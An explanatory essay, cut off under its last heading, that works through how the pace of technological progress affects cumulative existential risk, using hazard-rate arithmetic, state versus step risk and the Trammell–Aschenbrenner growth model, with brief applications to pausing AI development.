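# Is faster technological development safer than slower when dangerous and protective work both speed up?

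## What is being compared, and how risk over time is counted

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other loss that is equally complete and permanent. Natural disasters account for very little of it. Researchers worry mostly about human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. But technology also protects people, and the same growing economy produces both dangerous and protective technology. The question is whether humanity would be more or less likely to survive if work on both went faster.

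Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster technological development. People with that concern have usually wanted slower development. As examples, the paper cites environmentalists as early as 1972, when the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and business leaders, warned of limits to growth, and the 2023 appeals for a pause in AI development.

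Suppose, for example, that in twenty years a new technique will let a small group build a virus far worse than any natural one, and that in forty years vaccines will be able to stop any such virus in time. An attacker could succeed during the twenty years in between. If all the research went twice as fast, the technique would arrive in ten years and the vaccines in twenty. The dangerous period would last ten years instead of twenty, but it would also start ten years sooner.

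The argument for speed is that if protection eventually becomes good enough to stop attacks, the danger lies in the years before then. Faster development shortens that period, so a malicious group has less time to succeed by chance.

The reply is that the overall pace of development determines little about safety, because the danger may come from the inventions themselves and some protective work can't be sped up. Slowing down helps when someone can name a specific danger and a plan that needs the extra time, but otherwise it mostly causes delay.

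### Adding up danger over time

Comparing a short period of danger now with a long one later requires adding up risk over time. The usual tool is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate summed over the years is the cumulative risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner write as X. The chance of surviving the whole period is then e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

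A hazard rate of 1% a year for 10 years gives X = 0.1. The chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than the 10% you get by adding the yearly risks, because the world faces each year's risk only if it survived the years before. The gap is much larger over a century at the same rate, when X reaches 1 but the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Cutting X by 0.1 multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.105, whatever the remaining risk, so two people can compare policies by how much each policy reduces X without first agreeing on how dangerous everything else is.

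Over an unlimited future, any constant hazard rate is fatal, however small, because X keeps growing and the chance of survival goes to zero. Lasting survival is possible only if X stays finite, and for that the hazard rate has to fall, and fall fast enough. A rate that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade adds up to about 0.14 over all time, which leaves an 87% chance of survival. A rate that falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed, still adds up without limit. This is why so much writing on the subject leans on the idea of a "time of perils", the hypothesis that risk is high now and will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today and still hopes for a long future has to hope for something of this sort. (Their count covers human-made catastrophes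 only. For natural ones they cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues of less than one in 870,000 a year.)

The same arithmetic shows how the hazard can be higher this year but lower in total. In the pathogen case, using invented numbers, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year before the virus technique exists, 1% a year while the technique exists but the vaccines do not, and close enough to zero to ignore once the vaccines exist. At the ordinary pace, the world spends 20 years at 0.1% and 20 years at 1%, so X = 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and the chance of catastrophe is 19.7%. At double pace, each stage lasts half as long, so X is 0.11 and the chance is 10.4%.

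Yet in year 15 the hazard is ten times as high in the faster world as in the slower one. By year 20 the cumulative risk of catastrophe is 10.4% in the faster world and 2% in the slower world, and the slower world's cumulative risk does not catch up until year 29. A person who cares only about the next two decades therefore has good reason to prefer the slower path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in the slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, even where speed lowers total risk.

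The result in this example comes mostly from assuming that the hazard rate depends only on which stage the world has reached, not on how fast it got there.

### Four changes of pace

"Faster" can mean several things, and they have different effects on X.

A one-off leap forward moves the whole of civilisation ahead by some amount of time, after which progress continues at its old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this an advancement in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. It removes a slice from the curve of hazard over time, so its effect on risk depends on which slice it removes. In the pathogen case, a ten-year leap today removes ten years at 0.1%, and the dangerous window still lasts twenty years. The same leap in year 20 would remove ten years at 1%, which is ten times as much risk. These reductions require the leap to be permanent. If technology later drops back to its old path,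 the world has swapped some years at one hazard rate for the same number of years at another, which can raise or lower the total risk.

A lasting rise in the growth rate makes every later stage of development, including the dangerous window, both earlier and shorter. Ord calls this a speed-up, in which a society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Real speed-ups are hard to distinguish from advancements, which are one-time leaps forward. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought forward a change that was coming anyway, and Ord counts that as an advancement.

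A permanent halt freezes technology and whatever hazard comes with it, so survival is impossible in the very long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a related case, a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and after enough replays a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. But in the pathogen case, a halt today leaves a hazard of 0.1% a year, and the cumulative risk would take 220 years to match that of the ordinary path.

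Speeding up some technologies and not others changes the order in which they arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for doing this deliberately, by holding back dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom reasoned that a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential is probably infeasible, but that people can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, the New World could have escaped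 its massive pandemics.

With the invented hazard rates from above, the changes compare as follows.

| Change | Virus technique arrives | Vaccines arrive | X | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 20 | year 40 | 0.22 | 19.7% |
| Ten-year leap today | year 10 | year 30 | 0.21 | 18.9% |
| All research twice as fast | year 10 | year 20 | 0.11 | 10.4% |
| Permanent halt today | never | never | 0.1 per century, without limit | 9.5% in the first century, certain in the end |
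| Only vaccine research twice as fast | year 20 | year 20 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Only virus research twice as fast | year 10 | year 40 | 0.31 | 26.7% |

The dispute about pace concerns the third row, where all technical work, dangerous and protective, speeds up by the same factor. Evidence about the other rows does not settle it. Even if faster vaccine research would save the world and a total halt would be fatal, 2% growth could still be safer than 3%. In 2002 Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, with an exception for those made by responsible countries. If the numbers in the table are roughly right, equal advance is not neutral, because it halves the risk. It is harder to establish whether real dangers behave like the numbers in the table.

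### State risk and step risk

In the pathogen example, danger builds up with time, but not all danger does. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear arsenals. Each further year with the arsenals is another year in which a war may start. Step risk, which economists call transition risk, comes from making a particular advance, however long the world waits before making it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the example of creating the first superintelligent AI, where the danger comes in a single spike during the event or just after it.

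A step risk adds to X all at once, when the world takes the step. A step with a 5% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.051 to X whether it comes in ten years or in fifty, unless people use the time before it to make it safer. Doubling the speed of everything halves the time the world spends in a dangerous state but doesn't change where the step falls in the sequence of developments. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, there is generally a reason to get out of state risks as soon as possible, but no general presumption for or against postponing a step.

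### What "safer" means

Here, one path is safer than another if the catastrophe is less likely ever to happen on it. This definition ignores timing, so if catastrophe is certain on both paths, they count as equally safe even when it comes a century later on one of them. That is a limitation, since most people would want the extra century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that where long-run survival is impossible, acceleration can cut civilisation's life expectancy, a loss that the final chance of survival does not measure.

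The definition also leaves out the other benefits of growth, such as longer and more prosperous lives. These may well be large enough to decide what a government should do, but they are a separate matter from survival. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, 2024) illustrates the difference by imagining that all progress happens a year earlier. If humanity's end has an outside cause with a fixed date, such as the sun burning out, people give up a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality. If the end comes from humanity's own technology and also happens a year earlier, they lose a year at today's quality and gain nothing. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, the possible gain is worth nine present-day years and the possible loss is worth one, so advancing progress has positive expected value once the chance of an outside end exceeds 10%. This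 calculation doesn't assume that speed helps prevent a catastrophe.

Whether a uniform speed-up is safer therefore depends on several questions. How much exposure to danger does it remove, and does the danger come from waiting or from each new step? Does protective work, some of which takes the same calendar time at any pace, speed up as much as dangerous work? Does defence have the advantage over attack, and is that enough? Will a richer society buy more safety? Is there a specific danger, with a plan that needs time? All of these questions apply to the 2026 proposals to pace advanced AI.

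## Why speed can reduce danger: less time exposed

The argument that speed makes the world safer has four steps:

1. Until protection is good enough, malicious groups have some chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. Protective work will eventually end that chance.
3. Faster progress brings that day closer.
4. Attackers therefore have fewer years in which to get lucky, so it is less likely that any of them ever succeeds.

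Suppose attackers have a 0.5% chance of success each year, and full protection is 40 years away at today's pace. Cumulative risk X is 0.005 × 40 = 0.2, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. At double speed, the protective work takes 20 years, X is 0.1, and the chance is about 9.5%. At half speed, it takes 80 years and the chance is 33%. People do the same protective work in each case, and none of these results depends on catching attackers. The chance changes only because attackers have more or fewer years before the work is complete.

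This calculation assumes that the attackers' chance per calendar year stays at 0.5% when everything else goes twice as fast. But a uniform speed-up helps attackers too. A group that would have needed four years to build a weapon now needs two, so it can try twice as often in the same time. If that raised the yearly chance to 1%, X would again be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Doubling the speed lowers the risk here only if the yearly chance less than doubles.

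Attackers probably do need some things that depend on the passage of time rather than on technology, such as a lapse in security or a political crisis that brings them recruits. But technical ability also seems to matter a great deal. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. Leigh thinks terrorists kept trying and that lack of capability held them back. If he is right, their chances of success will rise as technology improves, and will rise sooner if it improves faster.

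Faster development can be safer overall even if each year becomes more dangerous, depending on why the yearly danger rises. If it rises because the world has reached a more dangerous stage of technology, faster development also ends that stage sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an early model of Aschenbrenner's in which faster growth makes each year more dangerous but may still be worth it because there are fewer dangerous years. If the danger rises because of the pace itself, ending the stage sooner may not make up for it.

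### The model behind the argument

The simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner leaves out any policy response to danger. The hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the technology level, a single number A that rises without limit. A covers all technology that affects the risk, so a given level might include both widespread ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to detect and vaccinate against them. The hazard rate can rise or fall as A rises, depending on whether the new technologies are on balance dangerous or protective.

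In this model, the pace of progress can affect risk only by changing how long the world spends at each level. The table shows this with invented hazard rates for five levels, first with 20 years at each dangerous level and then with 10.

| Technology level | Hazard rate per year | Added to X at normal speed | Added to X at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
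| 3 | 0.8% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 5 and above | close to zero | close to zero | close to zero |
| Total | | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The chance of survival is 73% at normal speed and 85% at double speed. The faster world goes through the same dangerous levels as the slower one but spends half as long at each.

The general version replaces the five levels with a continuous scale. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time:

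X = ∫ δ(A) dt

Let Ȧ stand for the rate at which technology advances, in units of A per year. Crossing a small stretch of technology dA then takes dA/Ȧ years. Substituting this for dt turns a sum over years into a sum over technology levels:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The sum now runs from today's level upward, and the world crosses each level exactly once at any speed. Since the speed of progress, Ȧ, is in the denominator, faster progress at any level reduces the risk at that level. As in the pathogen case, total risk falls even if the hazard rate rises at first.

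Doubling Ȧ at every level halves X, so the chance of survival becomes the square root of what it was. A 65% chance would rise to 81%, and a 25% chance to 50%. If technology grows at 3% instead of 2% for one year, the world makes a year and a half of ordinary progress in that year, and so avoids half a year at the current hazard rate. If that rate is 0.1% a year, X falls by only 0.0005.

All this holds only if X is finite. If X is infinite, doubling the speed doesn't help, because half of X is still infinite. But a speed that keeps increasing can make X finite. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A. If A grows by the same amount every year, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t and X is infinite. If A grows with the square of time, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t² and X is finite. Survival is then possible only on the faster path, even though technology advances forever on both.

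Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, and that it applies only if everything that determines the hazard rate, including protective work, speeds up together.

*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies the argument to artificial intelligence. In its example, developing AI safely takes ten steps, and taking them in five years instead of 20 means less total exposure to the risks. If the hazard per year is constant, this would cut the cumulative hazard by three quarters. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, taking them faster would not reduce it, because there would still be ten steps.

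### What a ten-year leap would buy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also estimate the effect of a sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of normal growth. They use a fuller version of their model, in which society gives up some consumption for safety as it gets richer. They set the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and let technology grow at 2% a year. The hazard rate also rises at 2% a year at first, then begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%.

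A ten-year leap today removes the next ten years from this path. Policy in the model depends on how advanced technology is and not on how it got there, so nothing else changes. The amount removed from X is the hazard over those ten years:

∫ 0.001 e^(0.02t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10, = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival therefore rises by a factor of e^0.011, or about 1.011, from about 65% to about 65.7%.

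Moving all of civilisation forward by a decade is far beyond what any research budget could do, yet it removes less than 3% of the total risk in the simulation, where X is about 0.43, because most of the danger comes after the ten years skipped. A lasting increase in speed reduces risk much more because it also shortens the time spent at each later technology level. If the hazard rate at each level stayed the same, permanently doubling the growth rate would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 81%.

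The 65% is illustrative rather than a forecast. The paper picked some of the parameters to make the illustration clear, including those that make the hazard rate peak in about 25 years. The estimate of 0.011 depends less on these choices because it uses only the hazard rate over the next decade. If the present hazard rate were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the same leap would reduce X by about 0.11.

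### Why a permanent halt is fatal in the model

Halting development holds A constant, which keeps the hazard rate constant too, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Aschenbrenner put this bluntly when promoting *The Risks of Stagnation*, an essay for a general audience: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

If a world that halts technological development still faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Its chance of lasting five thousand years is below 1%.

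The hazard rate might also drop if people stopped inventing things. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared an early draft, suspected it would fall close to zero because nobody would be creating new dangerous technologies. As a rough check, the commenter took Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of human-made existential catastrophe in the next 100 years and removed the risks that depend on future inventions, such as unaligned AI. This left a chance of between 0.3% and 4%.

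A reply in the same thread defended the model by pointing out that most of Ord's figure comes from things he expects to happen later this century, so the figure is much higher than today's hazard rate. If today's rate is 1% a century, most of that probably comes from dangers that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Stopping growth might then lower the rate only to 0.8%.

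Either way, the hazard rate stays above zero, which is enough for the model's result to hold. But the result has little bearing on the next few decades. At 0.8% a century, a halted world would take about 2,600 years to build up as much risk as Ord estimates for this century alone. A twenty-year slowdown to deal with a particular problem is far shorter than that.

In the model, a halt also freezes protective work, and most people who want a pause don't want that. Another commenter in the thread noted that if production stopped growing while safety research continued, the hazard rate could fall to zero. Gan (2026) models a pause of this kind for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. During the pause, AI systems already in use keep creating danger every month, as the exposure argument predicts. But the developer can also move its computing power to safety research, which makes all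 later systems less dangerous. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that standing still is not safe by default, but treats the choice as between two sets of risks, either of which could be larger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give stagnation a larger place in the revised version of their paper, released on 23 December 2025. Leigh's lecture cites a version dated 5 January 2026. In the abstract of the December 2024 draft, they asked whether acceleration raises or lowers total risk, and concluded that it typically raises it only if policy fails badly or if acceleration directly adds to the danger. In the revised abstract, they ask which growth rate minimises cumulative risk, and conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development raises consumption without adding to total risk. In the revision, they also criticise earlier work for assuming that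 stagnation is perfectly safe.

The new claim is in one way more modest, because if one growth rate minimises risk, faster growth increases it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, quotes a passage from the revised paper saying that the best rate may be finite if new technology brings its own dangers, but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. The essay concludes that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, but that doesn't follow from the passage. Zero growth can be too slow while today's growth is too fast, so applying the result requires an estimate of whether today's rate is above or below the best one.

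### Will the danger ever end?

The argument for speed depends heavily on the premise that protection will eventually outweigh danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model simply assumes this, and they acknowledge that the assumption is weak. If progress has so far made the world more dangerous, they write, following the model means speeding progress up in the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

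Hazard has risen so far, by their figures. They put today's human-made hazard at 0.1% a year, about 870 times the upper limit they cite for natural hazards, which were the only kind for most of human history. Leigh gives a reason to expect hazard to keep rising. A company that builds a more powerful technology keeps much of the profit, whereas defences also benefit its rivals and future generations, who pay nothing for them. Societies are therefore often "better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe", and put too little effort into protection.

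Leigh notes that economic development has made everyday life much safer through sanitation, health care and safer workplaces, and that better detection has reduced the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But those threats, unlike terrorists or hostile states, don't adapt to the defences against them.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether there is any good reason to think that the present is a time of perils that will give way to safety. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a summary of his paper, the best argument he finds is that richer societies will spend more on safety. He objects that the risk in this argument comes from consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology.

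Leigh's and Thorstad's doubts are about where the path leads, and a uniform speed-up doesn't change the path. Societies that neglect protection will neglect it to the same degree at twice the speed. Within the model, speed helps if protection eventually overcomes the danger and makes no difference to long-run survival if it doesn't, so even someone who shares these doubts has no reason to think that faster is less safe in the long run.

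Suppose protection has only a one-in-three chance of ever succeeding. If it succeeds, the chances of survival are the same as in the 40-year example, and otherwise catastrophe is certain. The overall chance of survival is then about 27% at normal speed and 30% at double speed. That is a gain of three percentage points, compared with almost nine if protection were certain to succeed.

But if protective work never brings the hazard rate down, speed can make catastrophe come sooner. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year forever, in step with technology, catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 135 years. If technology and the hazard rate grow at 4% a year instead, this happens after about 84 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is zero in both cases. Speeding up is therefore a bet that protective work will eventually reduce the hazard, and if it doesn't,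 catastrophe in this example becomes more likely than not about fifty years sooner.

Protective work might also reduce the danger without eliminating it. If the hazard rate in the 40-year example falls from 0.5% a year to 0.01% instead of to zero, X is infinite and, strictly speaking, speed makes no difference. Yet the chance of surviving the next thousand years is 74% at normal speed and 82% at double speed. So leaving a dangerous period early helps even if the later period isn't perfectly safe, as long as it is much safer than the present one.

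### Deutsch's version: learning faster than the enemy

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that nothing guarantees the survival of civilisation or of our species, but that people can survive and know in principle how. In a 2015 debate with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees shared Deutsch's optimism about technology but was much less optimistic about politics.

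In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by Walker, Deutsch said that "we are in serious danger" from bad actors, whom he called enemies of civilisation. He also said that the faster AI improves, the more he likes it. He credits the rapid progress since the Enlightenment to settled habits of finding fault with existing ideas, which the philosopher Karl Popper called traditions of criticism. Earlier societies kept themselves stable in ways that destroyed creativity.

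These views suggest a different argument for speed. Open societies can find and correct their mistakes, and enemies who reject criticism give up that ability. Defenders can then create knowledge faster than their enemies, an advantage they would lose by slowing down.

Deutsch thinks such enemies are rare, and guessed that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people in a world of 8 billion. To produce the 0.5% hazard rate of the 40-year example, each would need about a one-in-16,000 chance of success every year. The actual chance could be higher or lower depending on what technology lets one person do, which can change even if the number of dangerous people doesn't.

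Unlike the argument about exposure, this one has no end point. Pinker quoted Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable and solvable, and that solutions create new problems. If new dangers keep arriving, defenders have to stay ahead indefinitely, and a steady lead may only keep the hazard rate steady, which is eventually fatal. The lead would have to keep growing to make X finite.

The effect of speed also depends on who speeds up. Suppose the enemies of open societies invent little and take ten years to copy what others discover. If open societies make discoveries twice as fast and copying still takes ten years, their ten-year lead contains twice as much new knowledge. If copying also becomes twice as fast, the lead shrinks to five years and contains as much new knowledge as before. Deutsch's position therefore supports faster progress in open societies more clearly than it supports a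 uniform speed-up, which accelerates their enemies' copying by the same factor.

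## Whether the danger comes from waiting or from each new step

In the 40-year example, doubling the speed of all research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 9.5%, but only if attackers' yearly chances stay the same. If those chances double along with the speed, the chance of catastrophe is 18% again.

In that case, faster development changes only when a catastrophe would happen. If one happens, it comes after about 19 years on average at the normal pace and about 10 years at double pace.

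A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared the problem to walking or running a fixed distance in the rain. Running helps because you spend less time under the falling rain. If the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker. The argument for speed applies if danger builds up over time, like falling rain, but several writers have described dangers that are more like the motionless drops, which come with each new development however fast it happens.

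### Why speed might make no difference

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He adds that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", so people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

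Drawing faster doesn't change what is in the urn. If the thousandth ball is black, a civilisation reaches it after a century at ten draws a year, or after fifty years at twenty. Some white balls, such as medical advances, make later balls less dangerous. But a uniform speed-up doesn't change the order of the draws, so this protection still comes at the same point in the sequence.

The clearest cases of danger from a new step are inventions that do their damage at the moment of discovery. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 a bomb called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because scientists had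 assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not react. If the atmosphere had been able to ignite and the earlier calculation had missed it, the first test would have ended life on Earth, whether it took place in 1945 or in 1955.

A later test would have been safer only if people had used the extra years to check. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had left a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it could. If everything went twice as fast, the study would take five years, but the bomb would also be ready in half the time. People would know as much when they ran the test as they would have at the slower pace.

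Some danger still depends on speed in Bostrom's urn model, though. He also describes vulnerabilities that open and later close, and the exposure argument applies to the period in between. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, people discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. The vulnerable period begins with that discovery and ends when people can affordably keep such explosions from doing unacceptable damage.

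In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones studied how economic growth should change when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. In one of his models, a game of Russian roulette, nearly all new ideas raise consumption, but there is a tiny chance that a new idea will cause massive loss of life.

Suppose each doubling of technology carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. Ten doublings take about 350 years if technology grows at 2% a year, and about 175 years at 4%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe through all ten is about 60% in both cases. The important choice in such a model is when to stop. Under many standard assumptions about preferences, the value people place on staying alive rises faster than consumption. Safety therefore eventually matters more than further growth, and the best growth rate may then be zero.

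The hazard rate seems to have risen a great deal since the invention of nuclear weapons, which doesn't fit this simple version well. If every doubling is equally risky and technology grows steadily, the hazard rate never changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if growth has long been roughly constant and all the risk comes from new technology, a rising hazard rate means that each advance has become more dangerous than the last. Even then, speed makes no difference to total risk, because the world still makes each advance once.

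The researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view through a more general argument in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013). He argues that faster progress changes how soon people reach a given future, but not which future they reach, because nearly everything that could permanently change humanity's future comes from human activity. Better technology helps people cope with the problems this activity creates, but faster progress also brings those problems sooner. If the people of 1800 had started with the technology and institutions of 1900, their century would have been far more comfortable, but the wars and weapons of the twentieth century would have arrived about a hundred years earlier.

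Natural threats are an exception, since the chance of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how fast technology develops. But they are too rare to matter much here. At the upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, getting better protection in 20 years instead of 40 lowers X by at most 0.000023, compared with 0.1 for the attackers in the original example.

The weak point in the neutral view is its inference that a danger keeps pace with progress because people cause it. People built the nuclear arsenals, but a nuclear war could start in any year, even one in which nobody invents anything.

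### How strongly danger responds to speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a single formula that covers both views and the cases in between. If safety policy stays the same, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ

As before, A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the rate at which it advances. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α (alpha) describes how the danger changes as technology becomes more advanced, and ζ (zeta) describes how strongly the danger per year responds to the speed of progress. If ζ is zero, the danger per year doesn't depend on speed, and all the risk is state risk.

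Added up over technology levels, as in the simpler model, the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

In this formula, faster progress multiplies the danger per year by Ȧ^ζ and divides the number of years by Ȧ. If everything goes m times as fast, X changes by a factor of m^(ζ−1). Total risk therefore falls with speed if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises if ζ is above 1. The value of α affects the amount of risk, but not whether speed raises or lowers it.

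The table applies different values of ζ to the 40-year example, where the chance of catastrophe at normal speed is always 18%.

| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at half speed | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% a year | 33% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% a year | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 1% a year | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 1.4% a year | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 2% a year | 9.5% | 33% |

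When the danger comes from experiments, ζ describes what happens when people run several at once instead of one after another. Suppose two laboratories each plan an experiment with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If the experiments are unrelated, such as one in particle physics and one in virology, the total risk is about 2% whether they take place in the same year or in successive years. This is the case where ζ equals 1, which is the case Jones's model is based on.

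ζ is below 1 if running the experiments together lets them share protection. Suppose both involve viruses, and the country can afford one year of intensive wastewater monitoring, which would catch half of all escapes in time. If both experiments run in that year, the total risk is 1%. If they run in successive years, only one of them has the protection, and the total is 1.5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give wastewater monitoring as an example of a safeguard that reduces risk by the same proportion however many experiments are under way. Safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself offers no such saving.

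ζ is above 1 if the experiments are more dangerous together. This can happen because people lose the chance to learn from one before starting the next. Suppose the first experiment would reveal a flaw in a containment system that both laboratories use, and that fixing the flaw would halve the danger of the second. The total is then 1.5% in sequence but 2% if they run at the same time. After Castle Bravo, scientists could allow for the unexpected lithium reaction in later bombs. If they had set off several bombs of the same design at once, every one of them would have been far more powerful than planned.

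*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats learning about a technology's dangers as the main reason to limit how fast its use grows. A second reason is that slower growth gives people time to build institutions and technical safeguards. The paper allows that harms may become harder to fix once a technology is widely used.

However, learning does not by itself put ζ above 1. In a uniform speed-up, people would also analyse the first experiment twice as fast, so they could still fix the flaw before the second one began. Speed adds to the danger only if something that learning depends on does not speed up as much, such as the time a slow-acting harm takes to appear.

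Nobody can estimate ζ from past existential catastrophes, because there is no record of any. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous the world is today and which technologies are coming, but still disagree about whether faster development is safer.

### The safest pace when both kinds of risk are present

The real world contains both state risk and step risk. Suppose that today's hazard rate of 0.5% a year is the sum of the two, and that the state part stays constant until protection is complete. For the step part, let ζ be 2, so that doubling the speed makes it four times as large per year. Let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. The 40 years of work then take 40/v years, and the cumulative risk is

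X = (40/v) × (s + r × v²) = 40 × (s/v + r × v)

where s is the state part of today's hazard rate and r is the step part. The first term falls as speed increases, because there are fewer years of waiting. The second term rises, because people take the steps less safely. The sum is smallest when v equals the square root of s/r.

The table compares two worlds with the same hazard rate today. In the first, 0.1% a year comes from waiting and 0.4% from new steps. In the second, 0.4% comes from waiting and 0.1% from new steps.

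| Speed of progress | Chance of catastrophe if today's danger comes mostly from new steps | Chance of catastrophe if today's danger comes mostly from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of today's | 18% | 48% |
| Half of today's | 15% | 29% |
| Today's | 18% | 18% |
| Twice today's | 29% | 15% |
| Four times today's | 48% | 18% |

The safest speed is half of today's in the first world and twice today's in the second. To work out which world they were in, people would need to know how much of the danger would remain if nobody took any new steps this year, not just today's total hazard rate.

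This trade-off explains why the passage 2PM quotes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper allows for a safest growth rate that is finite but above zero. The rate is above zero because the years of waiting grow without limit as speed approaches zero. It can be finite if step risk is strictly convex, meaning each additional unit of speed adds more danger than the last.

Without that convexity, step risk alone does not justify slowing down. If ζ for the step part is 1, the steps add the same amount to X at any speed, while the state part still falls as speed rises, so faster progress is safer overall even if most of the danger comes from the steps. Someone who argues for slowing down because new inventions are dangerous therefore also has to explain why they would be more dangerous if they came faster.

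### Why a halt differs from a slowdown

A complete halt can reduce the risk from new inventions in a way that a slowdown cannot. Suppose ten risky inventions lie ahead, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe regardless of pace. The chance of surviving all ten is about 82%, whether they take fifty years or five hundred. If people stop for good after the third, they face only the first three risks and have about a 94% chance of surviving them.

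In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, a complete halt is the safest path whenever ζ is above zero, because the hazard rate falls to zero when progress stops. Among speeds above zero, faster can still be safer. The world eventually reaches every later technology at any of those speeds, so the choice of speed affects only how much risk it faces on the way.

Halting looks less attractive if some state risk remains. Suppose the world stops after the third invention and still faces a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. Skipping the last seven steps lowers X by about 0.14, but the remaining hazard adds that back in about 140 years. After that, the halted world has taken on more risk than one that went through the seven steps quickly and was safe afterwards.

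In Gan's model of AI, slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk while it lasts but only postpones the later steps, so it reduces total risk only if people use the time to make those steps or the later models safer.

### When progress also brings the end forward

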